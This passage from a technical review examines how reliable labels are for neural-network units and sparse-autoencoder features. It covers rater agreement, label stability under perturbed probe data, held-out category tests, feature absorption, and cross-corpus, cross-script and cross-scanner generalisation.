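To calculate this chance-corrected agreement for one type, researchers reduce every answer to "this type" or "another type". GPT-4 and the students each called 100 of the 500 features semantic, and 82 of these were the same features. They also agreed that 382 others were not semantic, so they agreed on 464 of 500, or 92.8%. Two judges who each picked 100 features at random would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. This gives

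κ = (0.928 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.78

The same calculation for "other" starts from 84.8% agreement and gives a κ of 0.53, slightly below the reported 0.58. The two types look fairly similar in percentage agreement, but κ shows how much weaker the agreement on "other" is.

The overall κ of 0.81 doesn't fit the values for the five types, because an overall κ is a weighted average of the values by type, and these would give about 0.75. The published table of answers compares GPT-4 with the students and gives an overall κ of 0.73. The 0.81 therefore probably measures how well the two students agreed with each other, while the figures by type measure how well the students agreed with GPT-4. If so, the drop from 0.81 to 0.58 is not a like-for-like comparison.

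The weak result for "other" is still plausible, because the type is defined only by the lack of a pattern, and a second reader may find one. The students moved 17 of GPT-4's 100 "other" features to prediction and 10 to lexical. Guo and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus sort 200 of the features. It agreed with GPT-4 least on "other" (0.68) and prediction (0.74), compared with 0.87 to 0.93 for the remaining types. Both comparisons involve GPT-4, so the definitions of these two types may be unclear, or GPT-4 may apply them inconsistently. The students' agreement with each other on each type would help decide between these explanations.

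Having 100 features of each type makes κ easier to compare, but κ can still be close to zero despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians judged tags that language models had given to health questions. Both found the same tag reasonable in 92–95% of cases, but κ was 0.00 to 0.18. If each clinician accepted 96% of tags, they would agree 92.3% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 93% would give a κ of 0.09. A low κ for one type of feature may therefore mean only that nearly all its labels were acceptable.

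High overall agreement can also hide unreliable labels for a rare category. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) used a language model to sort the SAE features of clinical models three times. For one of these clinical models, the three runs agreed on whether a feature was an artefact, for example of formatting, for 92.9% of features. Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two sets of answers, was 0.80. Much of this agreement came from features that were plainly not artefacts. Of the features that at least one run called an artefact, only 48% met the study's rule that all three runs call them artefacts and none link them to mortality.

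### Labels that change when the probe dataset changes

Another way to measure reliability is to alter the probe dataset slightly and see whether the labels stay the same. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, did this with Network Dissection and a scene classifier. For each unit, they altered fewer than 10% of the Broden images, by amounts too small to see, to weaken the unit's response to the concept in its label and strengthen its response to another. These alterations changed all the object, part, scene and material labels they tested, but a smaller share of the texture and colour labels.

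The difference may have more to do with layers than with kinds of category. Labels in later layers were generally more vulnerable. At the strongest setting, the changes altered 39% to 67% of labels in the first three layers tested and 96% to 100% in the last two. Colours and textures are most common in early layers, which may be why their labels changed less often. In the fourth layer tested, every label changed, including any for textures or colours. A fair comparison would look at different kinds within the same layer.

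The number of labels in each category may also contribute to the difference. Srivastava and colleagues count any new label as a change, even if "car" becomes "bus". Broden has 584 objects but only 11 colours, so an object label has many more similar alternatives.

A label can also be stable but wrong, for example if a program calls a window detector "chequered" every time. Texture labels were relatively stable in this experiment, but raters rejected most of the texture labels in AlexNet's last layer. Instability is a practical problem even without an attacker. Random noise too faint to notice changed up to 18% of Network Dissection's labels in the last layer, though less than 1% in the third.

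### Units, raters, vocabulary or score

Labels may be less reliable for one kind of category than for another because units of that kind respond less consistently. Alternatively, raters may find that kind harder to recognise, the vocabulary may lack the right words or require distinctions that nobody can see, or the score may work differently for the two kinds. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it is useful to know which one applies.

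Raters accepted a human label for 22 of the 23 texture units in AlexNet, so these units had a recognisable theme and the raters could recognise a label that fitted it. This leaves the vocabulary and the score as possible explanations. Broden has only 47 textures, while people could write any phrase they liked. The score may also favour textures, because IoU counts only images annotated for the same kind of concept, so a poor texture label can beat a better object label. To distinguish between these explanations, people could pick the best Broden concept for each of the 23 units. If raters accepted these choices, it would show that the score had missed a suitable label, while rejection would suggest that Broden lacked one.

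Experts' agreement about what a unit shows is best compared with the same experts' agreement about ordinary images. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, four pathologists sorted images into nine classes of colorectal tissue. Their agreement (Fleiss' κ) was 0.75 for real scans, 0.58 for images generated to match averaged activations from a middle layer, and 0.31 for images generated to maximise the network's output for one class. The raters and classes were the same, so the drop must come from the images. It may reflect what the network represents or the difficulty of generating realistic tissue. Using real patches that strongly activate single units would avoid the problem of unrealistic images.

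In the same study, κ for one set of generated cancer images was 0.59 when the answers had to distinguish closely related adenocarcinomas (cancers of gland-forming tissue), such as those of the colon and rectum. Merging these into one class raised κ to 0.82. The pathologists' answers had not changed, so much of the disagreement had come from a vocabulary with distinctions that were too fine. With eleven cancer types, merging raised κ only from 0.11 to 0.37, so fine distinctions explain just part of the disagreement there.

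Some variation in reliability between categories is normal even when no network is involved. In *Semantic Segmentation-Driven Image-Level Diagnosis of Liver Cancers* (2026), four pathologists marked cancer in real tissue images, and their agreement (κ) was 0.69, 0.73 and 0.76 for the three types of cancer. If the reliability of expert labels for units varied by a similar amount, the network would not be needed to explain the variation.

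Annotators can agree often because their labels are broad. Two linguists would probably agree on "plural nouns" for many of the 101 features that share this label in McCann's analysis. Kinds of category with a few broad labels may therefore look more reliable than those with many precise ones. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the number of different labels for each kind alongside its level of agreement.

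Researchers can test whether the units themselves cause a gap in reliability by mixing artificial units in with the real ones. They could take fifteen annotated patches of one texture, or of one object, and show them to raters as if a unit had selected them. If raters name the artificial texture and object sets equally well but do worse on real texture units, the real texture units are probably less consistent. If raters also do worse on the artificial texture sets, the raters or the vocabulary are at least part of the cause.

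## Testing a label on categories it was not based on

People can agree on a label without testing it on categories outside the unit's top examples. In a held-out category test, researchers label a unit using examples from some categories, use the label to predict the unit's responses to examples from others, and count the errors. Computer vision researchers tested classifiers in a similar way before sparse autoencoders or automatic labels came into use.

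### Attributes on unseen animals

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, tried to recognise classes of object without any training images of them. They relied on attributes, which are properties that many classes share. For example, a classifier for stripes could learn from tigers and then help to recognise zebras. Their dataset, Animals with Attributes, contains 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, according to *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification*, its page at the Austrian institute ISTA. An older table records how strongly people associate each kind of animal with each of 85 attributes.

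The lecture slides *learning using attributes* describe a program that trains a classifier for each attribute on classes that have images. It then applies these classifiers to a new image and compares the results with the attributes listed for each unseen class. Lampert and colleagues found that this works without any training images of the target classes, which is evidence that properties named by people can carry over to new categories. It is weaker evidence about any one attribute, because the program can identify an animal correctly even if several of the 85 classifiers fail. The table of attributes also has only one value per attribute for each class, so all of the roughly 600 images of an animal share that value, even those in which the attribute is not visible.

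Attribute classifiers can also learn the wrong property. Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014) warn in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share* that these classifiers tend to learn whatever appears alongside the attribute in the training images. If every striped animal stands in tall grass, the classifier may detect grass instead of stripes. Testing it on striped fish would reveal a mistake that more photographs of the same animals would not.

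Even a classifier that learns the right property may not work on every category, because fluffiness looks different on a dog and on a towel. Chen and Grauman (2014), in *Inferring Analogous Attributes*, measured how much this matters. One of their datasets had 9,600 ImageNet images covering 384 categories and 25 attributes. For each attribute, they trained a universal classifier that weighted all categories equally. On the same images, they also trained category-sensitive classifiers that penalised errors in one chosen category ten times as heavily. To imitate a category without training images, they used the closest category's classifier, such as the wolf's "furry" classifier for dogs. Finally, they inferred the missing classifier from patterns across many other category-attribute pairs.

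| Classifier (ImageNet) | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Chance | 0.518 |
| Borrowed from the closest category | 0.619 |
| Borrowed, plus one image from the category itself | 0.631 |
| Universal | 0.714 |
| Inferred from other categories and attributes | 0.726 |
| Category-sensitive | 0.730 |

The borrowed classifiers achieved about half of the category-sensitive classifiers' improvement over chance. The universal classifiers did much better, and Chen and Grauman report that these classifiers performed about equally well when trained without images from the category being tested. Learning from many categories therefore seems to help more than learning mainly from one similar category. By analogy, a unit's label probably generalises better if the unit's top examples come from many categories.

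The category-sensitive classifiers beat the universal ones by only 0.016 on average, both here and on a dataset of scenes, but the gap varied widely. A classifier inferred for the category helped most when the attribute looked unusual in that category, as with the spots on a killer whale. The universal classifier was better for attributes that look much the same in every category, such as "black".

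These results concern classifiers trained to detect a named attribute, whereas units are not trained to match the labels they later receive. A "striped" classifier that misses striped fish has been partly unsuccessful in training, but its name still describes its purpose, while a unit's "striped" label is wrong and needs to change if the unit misses those fish. The two studies therefore can't be used to estimate how often unit labels hold in new categories.

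### Running the test on a unit

To test a unit's label, researchers divide the categories into two groups before anyone looks at the unit's top examples. The labeller sees inputs from the first group only. The researchers also use this group to set the threshold above which the unit counts as active, since a threshold chosen later could hide either kind of error. For each category in the second, held-out group, they collect inputs with the concept and similar inputs without it, such as radiators for the label "striped".

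Suppose the invented "striped" channel got its label from animals with fur and from clothes, and the researchers held out three categories with 100 images each:

| Held-out category | Active on striped images | Active on images without stripes | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 10% | 60% |
| Household goods | 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 20% | 70% |
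| Fish | 10 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 80% | 4% |

Across all three categories, the miss rate is 37% and the false-alarm rate is 45%. These totals make the label look mediocre in every category, but the separate rows suggest an explanation for the errors. If the false alarms are mostly radiators and window blinds, and the missed fish have faint, blurred stripes, the channel probably responds to sharp parallel edges.

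Şenel and colleagues ran an easier test, on unseen members of known categories. They fitted each category on 60% of its words by calculating the Bhattacharyya distance between these words and the rest of the vocabulary in each dimension. They kept the 5 to 300 largest distances as weights and gave each a sign for the direction in which the category's words lean. They then scored every word in the vocabulary for the category by taking a weighted sum of its dimensions.

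They next checked where the remaining 40% of the words ranked. For a category with n of these test words, they counted how many came in the top n, 3n or 5n, ignoring the training words, and repeated this for ten random splits. An average category has about 36 test words, so the most lenient count covers the top 180 of roughly 50,000 words, where a random ranking would place only about 0.4% of the test words. Using only the 25 largest weights per category, the method found more of the test words than a simpler method based on category averages found with any number of weights.

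This is good evidence that the weights capture more than the particular words used to calculate them. But the score combines many dimensions, so it does not test a label for any one of them. The test also uses the same categories as the weight calculation. If "boil", "dough" and "grill" determine the weights for cooking, "roast" is a new word from a familiar category. To test a label on held-out categories, researchers could base the label "living things" on words for mammals and birds, then test it on words for insects and trees.

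The word scores also show that some false alarms come from omissions in the category list. "Soldier" scored highly for jobs, people, pirates and weapons, but SEMCAT lists it in none of them. A strict count would treat all four as errors, even though a soldier is a person and has a job. Researchers should therefore check the false alarms before they change a label.

### Legs, horses and dogs

Broden's merged concepts can give a channel a label that is too broad. Broden has a single concept for legs, so if a channel responds to animal legs but not human ones, the program still compares it with every leg in the dataset. Suppose animal legs cover 4,000 pixels and human legs cover 6,000. The channel's mask covers 3,000 pixels, of which 2,000 lie on animal legs and none on human legs. Its IoU with "leg" is 2,000/11,000, or 0.18, far above the cut-off of 0.04, so "leg" can become its label. Its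 IoU with "animal leg" would be 2,000/5,000, or 0.40, but Broden has no such concept.

In the invented case, the channel misses half of the animal-leg pixels and all of the human-leg pixels. Its label should be "animal leg", because "leg" wrongly implies that it will respond to people's legs. Researchers could discover this without drawing new outlines. A pixel on a cat's leg is already labelled both "cat" and "leg", so they could calculate the miss rate separately for cats, dogs, horses and people.

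The opposite error is a label that is too narrow. In a GoogLeNet image classifier trained on photographs of places, Zhou and colleagues found a unit that responds to both horses and dogs. If this unit were labelled "horse", only photographs of other animals would reveal the error. Another unit in the same network responds to jets and white ellipsoids, so the label "jet" would also be too narrow.

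"Horse or dog" would fit the first unit better, but it can't be used to predict how the unit responds to cows. Researchers could widen the label to "four-legged animal", but the unit might instead respond to brown fur. The fur explanation is plausible because of another experiment, in which Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier to recognise places. Two units that had responded to dogs came to respond to horses and cows, and units' old and new concepts often had similar colours or textures. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could use elephants, which have four legs but little hair, and fur coats, which have no legs, as held-out categories.

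### SAE features with exceptions

An SAE feature can also miss part of a category because another feature responds instead. Bricken and colleagues (2023) described feature splitting, in which a concept that has one feature in a small SAE has several narrower features in a larger one. For example, "mathematics" may split into "algebra" and "geometry". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an SAE with one feature for words that start with lower-case "l" and another for those that start with capital "L". The label "starts with L" would be too broad for either feature, but the pattern is easy to see and a narrower label solves the problem.

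Chanin and colleagues also identified a less obvious problem, which they named feature absorption. In an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It responded to most such words but not to "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature's direction overlapped slightly with the direction for "starts with S". This overlap was about a fifth of the general feature's, but the "short" feature activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of information about the first letter.

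Chanin and colleagues then switched features off while the model named the first letter of "short". Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. After they removed the part of its direction that overlapped with "starts with S", switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So for this word, the model got its information about the first letter from the "short" feature.

The training penalty on active features favours this arrangement. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" have length 1 and are at right angles, and the model's activation contains one unit of each. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs two active features, whose activations sum to 2. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions can reproduce the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Using the single feature lowers the penalty, whether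 it applies to the number of active features or the sum of their activations. The general "starts with S" feature remains in the SAE because it is still useful for other words that start with S, but it does not activate on "short".

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which they knew the true features. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and three others in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features occurred only with the common one, the SAE learned a unit that responded to the common feature except when the rarer one was present. This unit misses a fifth of the inputs it should respond to. It has no false alarms, so checking its top examples would not reveal the problem.

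They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, several hundred in all, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. They counted a case only when the general features did not activate at all and one other feature had a much larger effect than the rest, so their figures are probably too low.

Newer training methods reduce absorption but do not eliminate it. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first-letter test on SAEs with 65,536 features, again for Gemma 2 2B. A standard design (Batch TopK) had an absorption rate of 19%. The rate was 8% for OrtSAE, which penalises features with similar directions, and 7% for the paper's own method, which also discourages similar features from sharing a concept. These two rates are too close to distinguish with five training runs each. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested sets of features, had the lowest rate, 4%, but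 reproduced the model's activations less accurately.

First letters are convenient to test because the right answer is never in doubt, but they are not semantic categories. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, also measured absorption in ten families of words, including animals, countries, colours and months. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, absorption averaged 46.4% for the best standard SAE and 23.9% for their own design. The measure also counts cases in which the main features respond weakly and other features make up the difference, so these figures are not miss rates. They still suggest that a label such as "animal" or "country" often covers only part of what the SAE uses to represent that category.

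In this design, a unit is a group of six directions, while a standard SAE feature has one. This suits concepts such as months, which some language models arrange in a ring that a single direction can't describe. Absorption rose to 43.4% with two directions per group, so most of the improvement depends on group size. The larger units were also slightly harder to label, perhaps because a unit that covers more of a category is harder to describe in one phrase. Descriptions written by a language model predicted the larger units' activity with 83.2% accuracy, compared with 86.3% to 88.4% for standard SAEs.

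*HiPACE* (2026) reports that comparing the features' directions revealed signs of a hierarchy that a measure based only on which features were active had missed.

Because of absorption, researchers need to count misses for each member of a category as well as for the category as a whole. Suppose a feature labelled "animal" responds to 95 of 100 animal words. Its miss rate is 5% if every word counts equally. But if the five missed words include "dog" and "cat", the feature might miss 40% of the mentions of animals in ordinary text. This is realistic because a separate feature for a common word reduces an SAE's training loss more than one for a rare word.

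### Expert labels on held-out categories

None of this work tests an expert's label for a unit on a category that was left out of the labelling. The medical studies by Wu and colleagues, Zafeiriou and colleagues, and Bouchacourt and Brison used new images or texts but not held-out categories, so they provide no estimate of how often an expert label remains accurate in a new category.

A direct test would be feasible in mammography. Researchers could remove images of surgical scars, which can also have a spiky outline, before selecting the top patches for experts to label. If the experts labelled a unit "masses with spiculated edge", the label would imply that the unit does not respond to scars where there is no mass. If the unit responded to most of the held-out scars, the label would be too narrow, and a clinician who relied on it could mistake a response to a harmless scar for evidence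 of a mass.

### Revising a label after a failed test

The pattern of errors usually suggests how to change the label:

| Errors on held-out inputs | Change to the label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misses throughout a category, few false alarms | Narrow it | "leg" becomes "animal leg" |
| Few misses, false alarms with something in common | Widen it | "horse" becomes "four-legged animal", if cows and elephants also activate the unit |
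| Misses on a few members, while another unit responds to them | Keep it and list the exceptions | "starts with S, except 'short'" |
| Many errors of both kinds | Replace it | "striped" becomes "sharp parallel edges" |

Before narrowing a label, researchers should check whether the unit does not respond to the missed inputs at all or responds just below the threshold. If it responds weakly to human legs and strongly to animal legs, "leg, especially of animals" is more accurate than "animal leg". With an SAE, they should also look for another feature that responds to the missed inputs and switch it off, as Chanin and colleagues did. If this removes the general information, the model does represent the concept on those inputs, and researchers need to track both features to monitor it.

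A label should have few exceptions, because one with an exception for every miss will fit all the tested inputs and still be a poor guide to new ones. "Starts with S, except 'short'" is useful, but a list of forty exceptions suggests that the label is wrong or that the concept is spread over many features. Widening a label also calls for restraint, since "animal, vehicle or building" may have few errors only because it covers most of the photographs.

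A revised label also needs new test categories, because the fish, radiators and window blinds are now part of the evidence for "sharp parallel edges". Researchers should therefore set some categories aside from the start. For this channel, they could use railway tracks, ploughed fields and sheet music, as long as nobody has looked at the channel's responses to them.

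## Testing a label on other data and in other languages

Researchers can also keep the concept fixed and take inputs from a different source, such as another collection of texts, another language or another hospital's scanner. This matters because labellers usually see top examples from a single source, while the people who rely on the label may work with a different one.

### Different corpora, different patterns

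An early experiment on BERT, a language model from 2018, suggested that a neuron's label can depend on the text used to choose it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the model and recorded the activations of the 768 neurons in its last layer. On questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, so "song titles" looked like a good label. On passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium. On sentences from novels, the top examples described people taking a document out of a briefcase or a business card out of a pocket. Each list suggests a clear label, but the three labels are unrelated.

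To test whether neuron 221 was unusual, two annotators looked at each of 87 sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether a set held top examples or random sentences. Some sets came from neurons and others from random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all 768 neurons.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
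|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest value along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The mammogram surveys lacked a control like the random sets, which show that the annotators did not see patterns everywhere. But the annotators found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, so a theme in a neuron's top ten sentences is weak evidence that BERT uses that particular neuron to represent it.

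Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, but it is unclear how much of this comes from changing the corpus. Annotators could record several patterns in one set, and the results list only 25 sets for neurons, which is one per neuron if all 25 neurons were different. Neuron 221 is therefore clearer evidence of the problem than the average.

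They propose three causes. The first is that each corpus covers a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could tell which corpus a sentence came from using its 768 numbers, so the top sentences of different corpora come from different regions of BERT's space. The second is that BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the top ten often come from one neighbourhood and share a topic, even if that topic does not generally become more common as the neuron's activation rises. The third is human error, since some annotators found about three times as many patterns per set as others.

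A few outlying sentences also took up a large share of the lists. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. Removing them did not make the illusion disappear.

Some relationships between a neuron's activation and word frequency hold across corpora, but most appear in only some of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each of four corpora into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words occurred in each group. Within a single corpus, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora, though this is still far more than chance would produce in all four.

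It is safer to look at a separate list of top sentences for each corpus than to pool the corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations in two corpora and found that the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the second, so a combined top ten would have completely hidden the second corpus's pattern.

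Image networks may be less prone to this problem. Zhou and colleagues replaced the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them. The mixtures kept all the information, but the number of different Broden concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. So single channels in AlexNet are better candidates for labels than random directions. The scoring may explain part of the contrast with BERT, because some mixtures still had top images that looked consistent, and only the IoU over the whole dataset showed that they matched the concept less well.

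### One network, two image datasets

Labels for image channels also depend on the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues applied Network Dissection twice to a scene-recognition network, once with Broden's images from ADE20k and once with its images from Pascal. They compared the labels of 123 units that passed the IoU cut-off of 0.04 on both sets of images.

| Unit | Label from ADE20k (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
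|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 386 | autobus (0.067) | bus (0.200) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV monitor (0.086) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues report 60 units with very different labels in the main text of their paper and 69 in the supplement. They do not explain the discrepancy, which may come from borderline pairs such as "runway" and "airplane". By either count, about half of the labels changed substantially.

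Multiple meanings seem to explain only about a tenth of the label changes. If unit 239 responded to both pool tables and horses, its label in each dataset would be whichever concept had more pictures there, and both labels would be correct but incomplete. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this explanation by scoring the 69 units on both of their concepts, and only 7 passed the cut-off for both.

The true share could be higher, because a concept's rarity limits the IoU a channel can reach. A channel's mask covers 0.5% of all pixels. If dogs cover only 0.01% of the pixels in a dataset, the IoU with "dog" cannot exceed 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, even if the channel responds to every dog. This could matter here, since dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Some labels were also poor to begin with. "Tent" passed the cut-off by just 0.002, so its replacement by "bus" is weak evidence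 about how stable good labels are.

Bedroom images also differ between the datasets. Pascal's tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. The word lists differ too, with "plane" in ADE20k and "airplane" in Pascal. That difference is harmless, but if one list lacks a concept altogether, the unit must get a different label even if it behaves the same way. A cleaner comparison would use only concepts that both datasets annotate, and would report the original label's IoU on the second dataset as well as the label that scores highest there.

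Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's last layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the network's own predictions. The retrained layer reproduced them for 75.7% of images from ADE20k and 63.7% from Pascal, so ADE20k is the better match. The advice makes sense for writing labels, but a less similar dataset is more informative for testing them, because an auditor also needs to know what a unit does on unfamiliar images.

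### The same sentence in two alphabets

Two datasets differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference caused a label to fail. Karne avoided this problem by using Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A program can convert one alphabet into the other without losing anything, so the two versions of a sentence have the same language, wording and meaning.

The study uses 300 sentences from a public collection of professional translations, taken in roughly equal numbers from news, educational books and travel guides. Each exists in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a paraphrase of each English sentence and translated the paraphrase into the other languages. Native speakers checked the results and corrected 4% of the English paraphrases, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian.

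Karne ran the sentences through Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, and recorded which SAE features were active at the end of each sentence. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase shared, on average, 39% of the features active in either, despite their different alphabets and wording, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. Many features therefore respond to something that is preserved in translation, so it is reasonable to label them by meaning.

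The test of the labels had four steps:

1. For each sentence, Karne kept the features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase.
2. Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features, supplied their labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written one set and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite another.
3. Another language model removed labels about spelling, formatting or a particular language, which made up a third of Claude's. The remaining labels named content, such as "political leaders" or "musical instruments".
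4. Karne checked whether each feature was also active on the English paraphrase, the Russian original and the two Serbian versions. If it was not, this counted as a miss.

These are the miss rates for the features with Claude's labels:

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
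| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features missed 7.3% of English paraphrases and an average of 30.1% of Serbian sentences. For example, a feature labelled "political leaders" responded to the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a speech by China's president Hu, but not to the Cyrillic Serbian version.

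The fourfold gap is partly due to how the features were selected. Every feature in the test had already responded to the English original, so it was more likely to respond to a rewording of the same sentence. Karne therefore treats the gaps between languages as upper limits. The comparison between alphabets does not have this problem, because neither Serbian version was used to choose the features. The miss rate for Cyrillic was 1.35 times the rate for the Latin alphabet (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48).

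A difference in meaning cannot explain that ratio. The way the model splits words into pieces might, since it uses about 2.3 pieces per word for Serbian in Cyrillic script and 2.0 in Latin. Karne found that this difference explained only 3% of the variation in how many features the two versions shared, but that check used the overlap between whole sets of features, not the miss rates.

Karne's preferred explanation is the amount of training data. English makes up 40–45% of the pages in a large crawl of the web, Russian 6–7% and Serbian under 0.3%, and Serbian websites probably use Latin letters more often than Cyrillic. The miss rates rise in the same order. This fits the explanation, but testing it would require models trained on different amounts of Cyrillic Serbian.

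Larger models had lower miss rates in Serbian but not in English. In the deepest layer tested, and with Gemini's labels throughout, the average Serbian miss rate was 53.8% for the Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, 32.6% for the one with 12 billion and 26.3% for the one with 27 billion. The English rates were 5.9%, 10.0% and 7.9%.

The model may have represented the concept even where this study recorded a miss. Karne read the features only at the last position of each sentence, so a feature active only on an earlier word would count as a miss. A more general feature may also have activated in place of the labelled one, much as other features do in absorption. Anyone monitoring only the labelled feature would then be misled, but monitoring a group of related features might avoid this.

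### What carries over to expert labels

Language models wrote all the labels in the Serbian study, but expert labels would mostly not have lowered the miss rates. When Karne repeated the analysis without removing any labels, the ratios between the alphabets hardly changed. They were also nearly the same with Gemini's labels as with Claude's. The misses come from the features, so a political scientist who had looked at the same examples and written "political leaders" would have been wrong about the same Cyrillic sentences.

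Experts might do better with another kind of error. Karne inspected 60 of the misses by hand. The label fitted the feature's top examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. One feature labelled "historical events" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about a photographer who died in hospital. The label was a poor guide even in English, since nobody would have predicted that activation from it. An expert who also saw weaker examples might have chosen a better label.

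These cases also make the 30.1% harder to interpret. Leaving them out would remove some misses but also sentences to which the feature responded in Serbian, and Karne did not check how many of those lacked the concept, so the miss rate for sentences that clearly contain the concept could be higher or lower than 30.1%. Karne was the only judge and could see which alphabet each feature had missed.

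Even an expert who sees only English examples cannot tell that a feature is less reliable in Serbian. Karne suggests drawing the top examples from several languages, or flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent inputs. Flagging suits expert labelling well because a program can do it, and the experts then only need to re-examine the flagged features.

The percentages should not be applied to medical images or even to other kinds of text. When Bouchacourt and Brison reused their descriptions on new collections of medical texts, their predictions also became less accurate, but the two researchers measured correlation, not misses. The design of the Serbian test is easier to reuse, because pathologists have scans of the same tissue from different machines, which are much like one sentence in two alphabets.

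### Pathology labels in other hospitals and on other scanners

Zafeiriou and colleagues named 69 SAE features by fitting them to pathologists' outlines of prostate tissue, then tested those names on data from several sources. To score a name, they summed the activations of all features with that name at each point of an image and checked whether the total was higher where the named structure was present.

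They first tested the names on samples outlined by panels of pathologists whose outlines were not used in the fitting. The AUROC was highest for cords (0.949) and solid groups (0.943), followed by well-formed glands (0.921) and cribriform glands (0.899). It was much lower for poorly formed and fused glands (0.759) and for comedonecrosis (0.719). The first four names describe features that other pathologists would recognise.

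They then tested the cribriform features, without retraining, on biopsies from another hospital. The AUROC for detecting cribriform glands in a patch of tissue was 0.849. It fell to 0.789 when all the patches showed Gleason pattern 4, which includes cribriform glands. This second test is harder and more relevant to the label, because features that responded to pattern 4 in general could do well on the first. The test images came from only 21 patients, and the confidence interval for the harder test runs from 0.629 to 0.963. The label seems to apply to the new hospital's biopsies, but there is too little data to tell how well.

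For pattern 5, Zafeiriou and colleagues combined the features for cords, solid groups and comedonecrosis. On 101 new samples, the AUROC was between 0.846 and 0.919, depending on which of six pathologists provided the reference. This is good evidence for the three names as a group, but it doesn't support each name separately, because the combined score would be high even if the features for comedonecrosis responded only to cords. Zafeiriou and colleagues did not test the names for well-formed or poorly formed glands outside the original collection.

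The names also worked with other SAEs. Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated the fitting seven times, including three times with SAEs they trained separately. For five of the six structures, the AUROC varied by less than 0.01. For comedonecrosis it ranged from 0.719 to 0.860, probably because it had few annotations and only five features.

The scanner comparison used 323 biopsies that a laboratory had scanned on three machines. The table shows how well the system's grades agreed with those of two pathologists (weighted κ) and what share of the activation in tumour tissue came from named features. The Leica figures include 16 more biopsies.

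| Scanner | Agreement with pathologist 1 | Agreement with pathologist 2 | Share from named features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leica | 0.804 | 0.746 | 38% |
| Grundium | 0.812 | 0.795 | 38% |
| Hamamatsu | 0.660 | 0.634 | 31% |

The two pathologists agreed with each other at 0.811, so the system came close to human agreement on two scanners but fell well short on the third, the Hamamatsu. The named features also contributed less on the Hamamatsu scans. This suggests that some of them missed structures there, but nobody had outlined the structures on these biopsies to confirm it. The fault may also lie in the image model that supplies the SAE's input, since a grading network that used this model's output without the SAE also lost accuracy on that scanner. Pathologists could settle the question by outlining cribriform glands on the Leica scans. A program could then transfer the outlines to the other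 two scans of the same tissue, and researchers could measure how often the cribriform features miss glands on each scanner.

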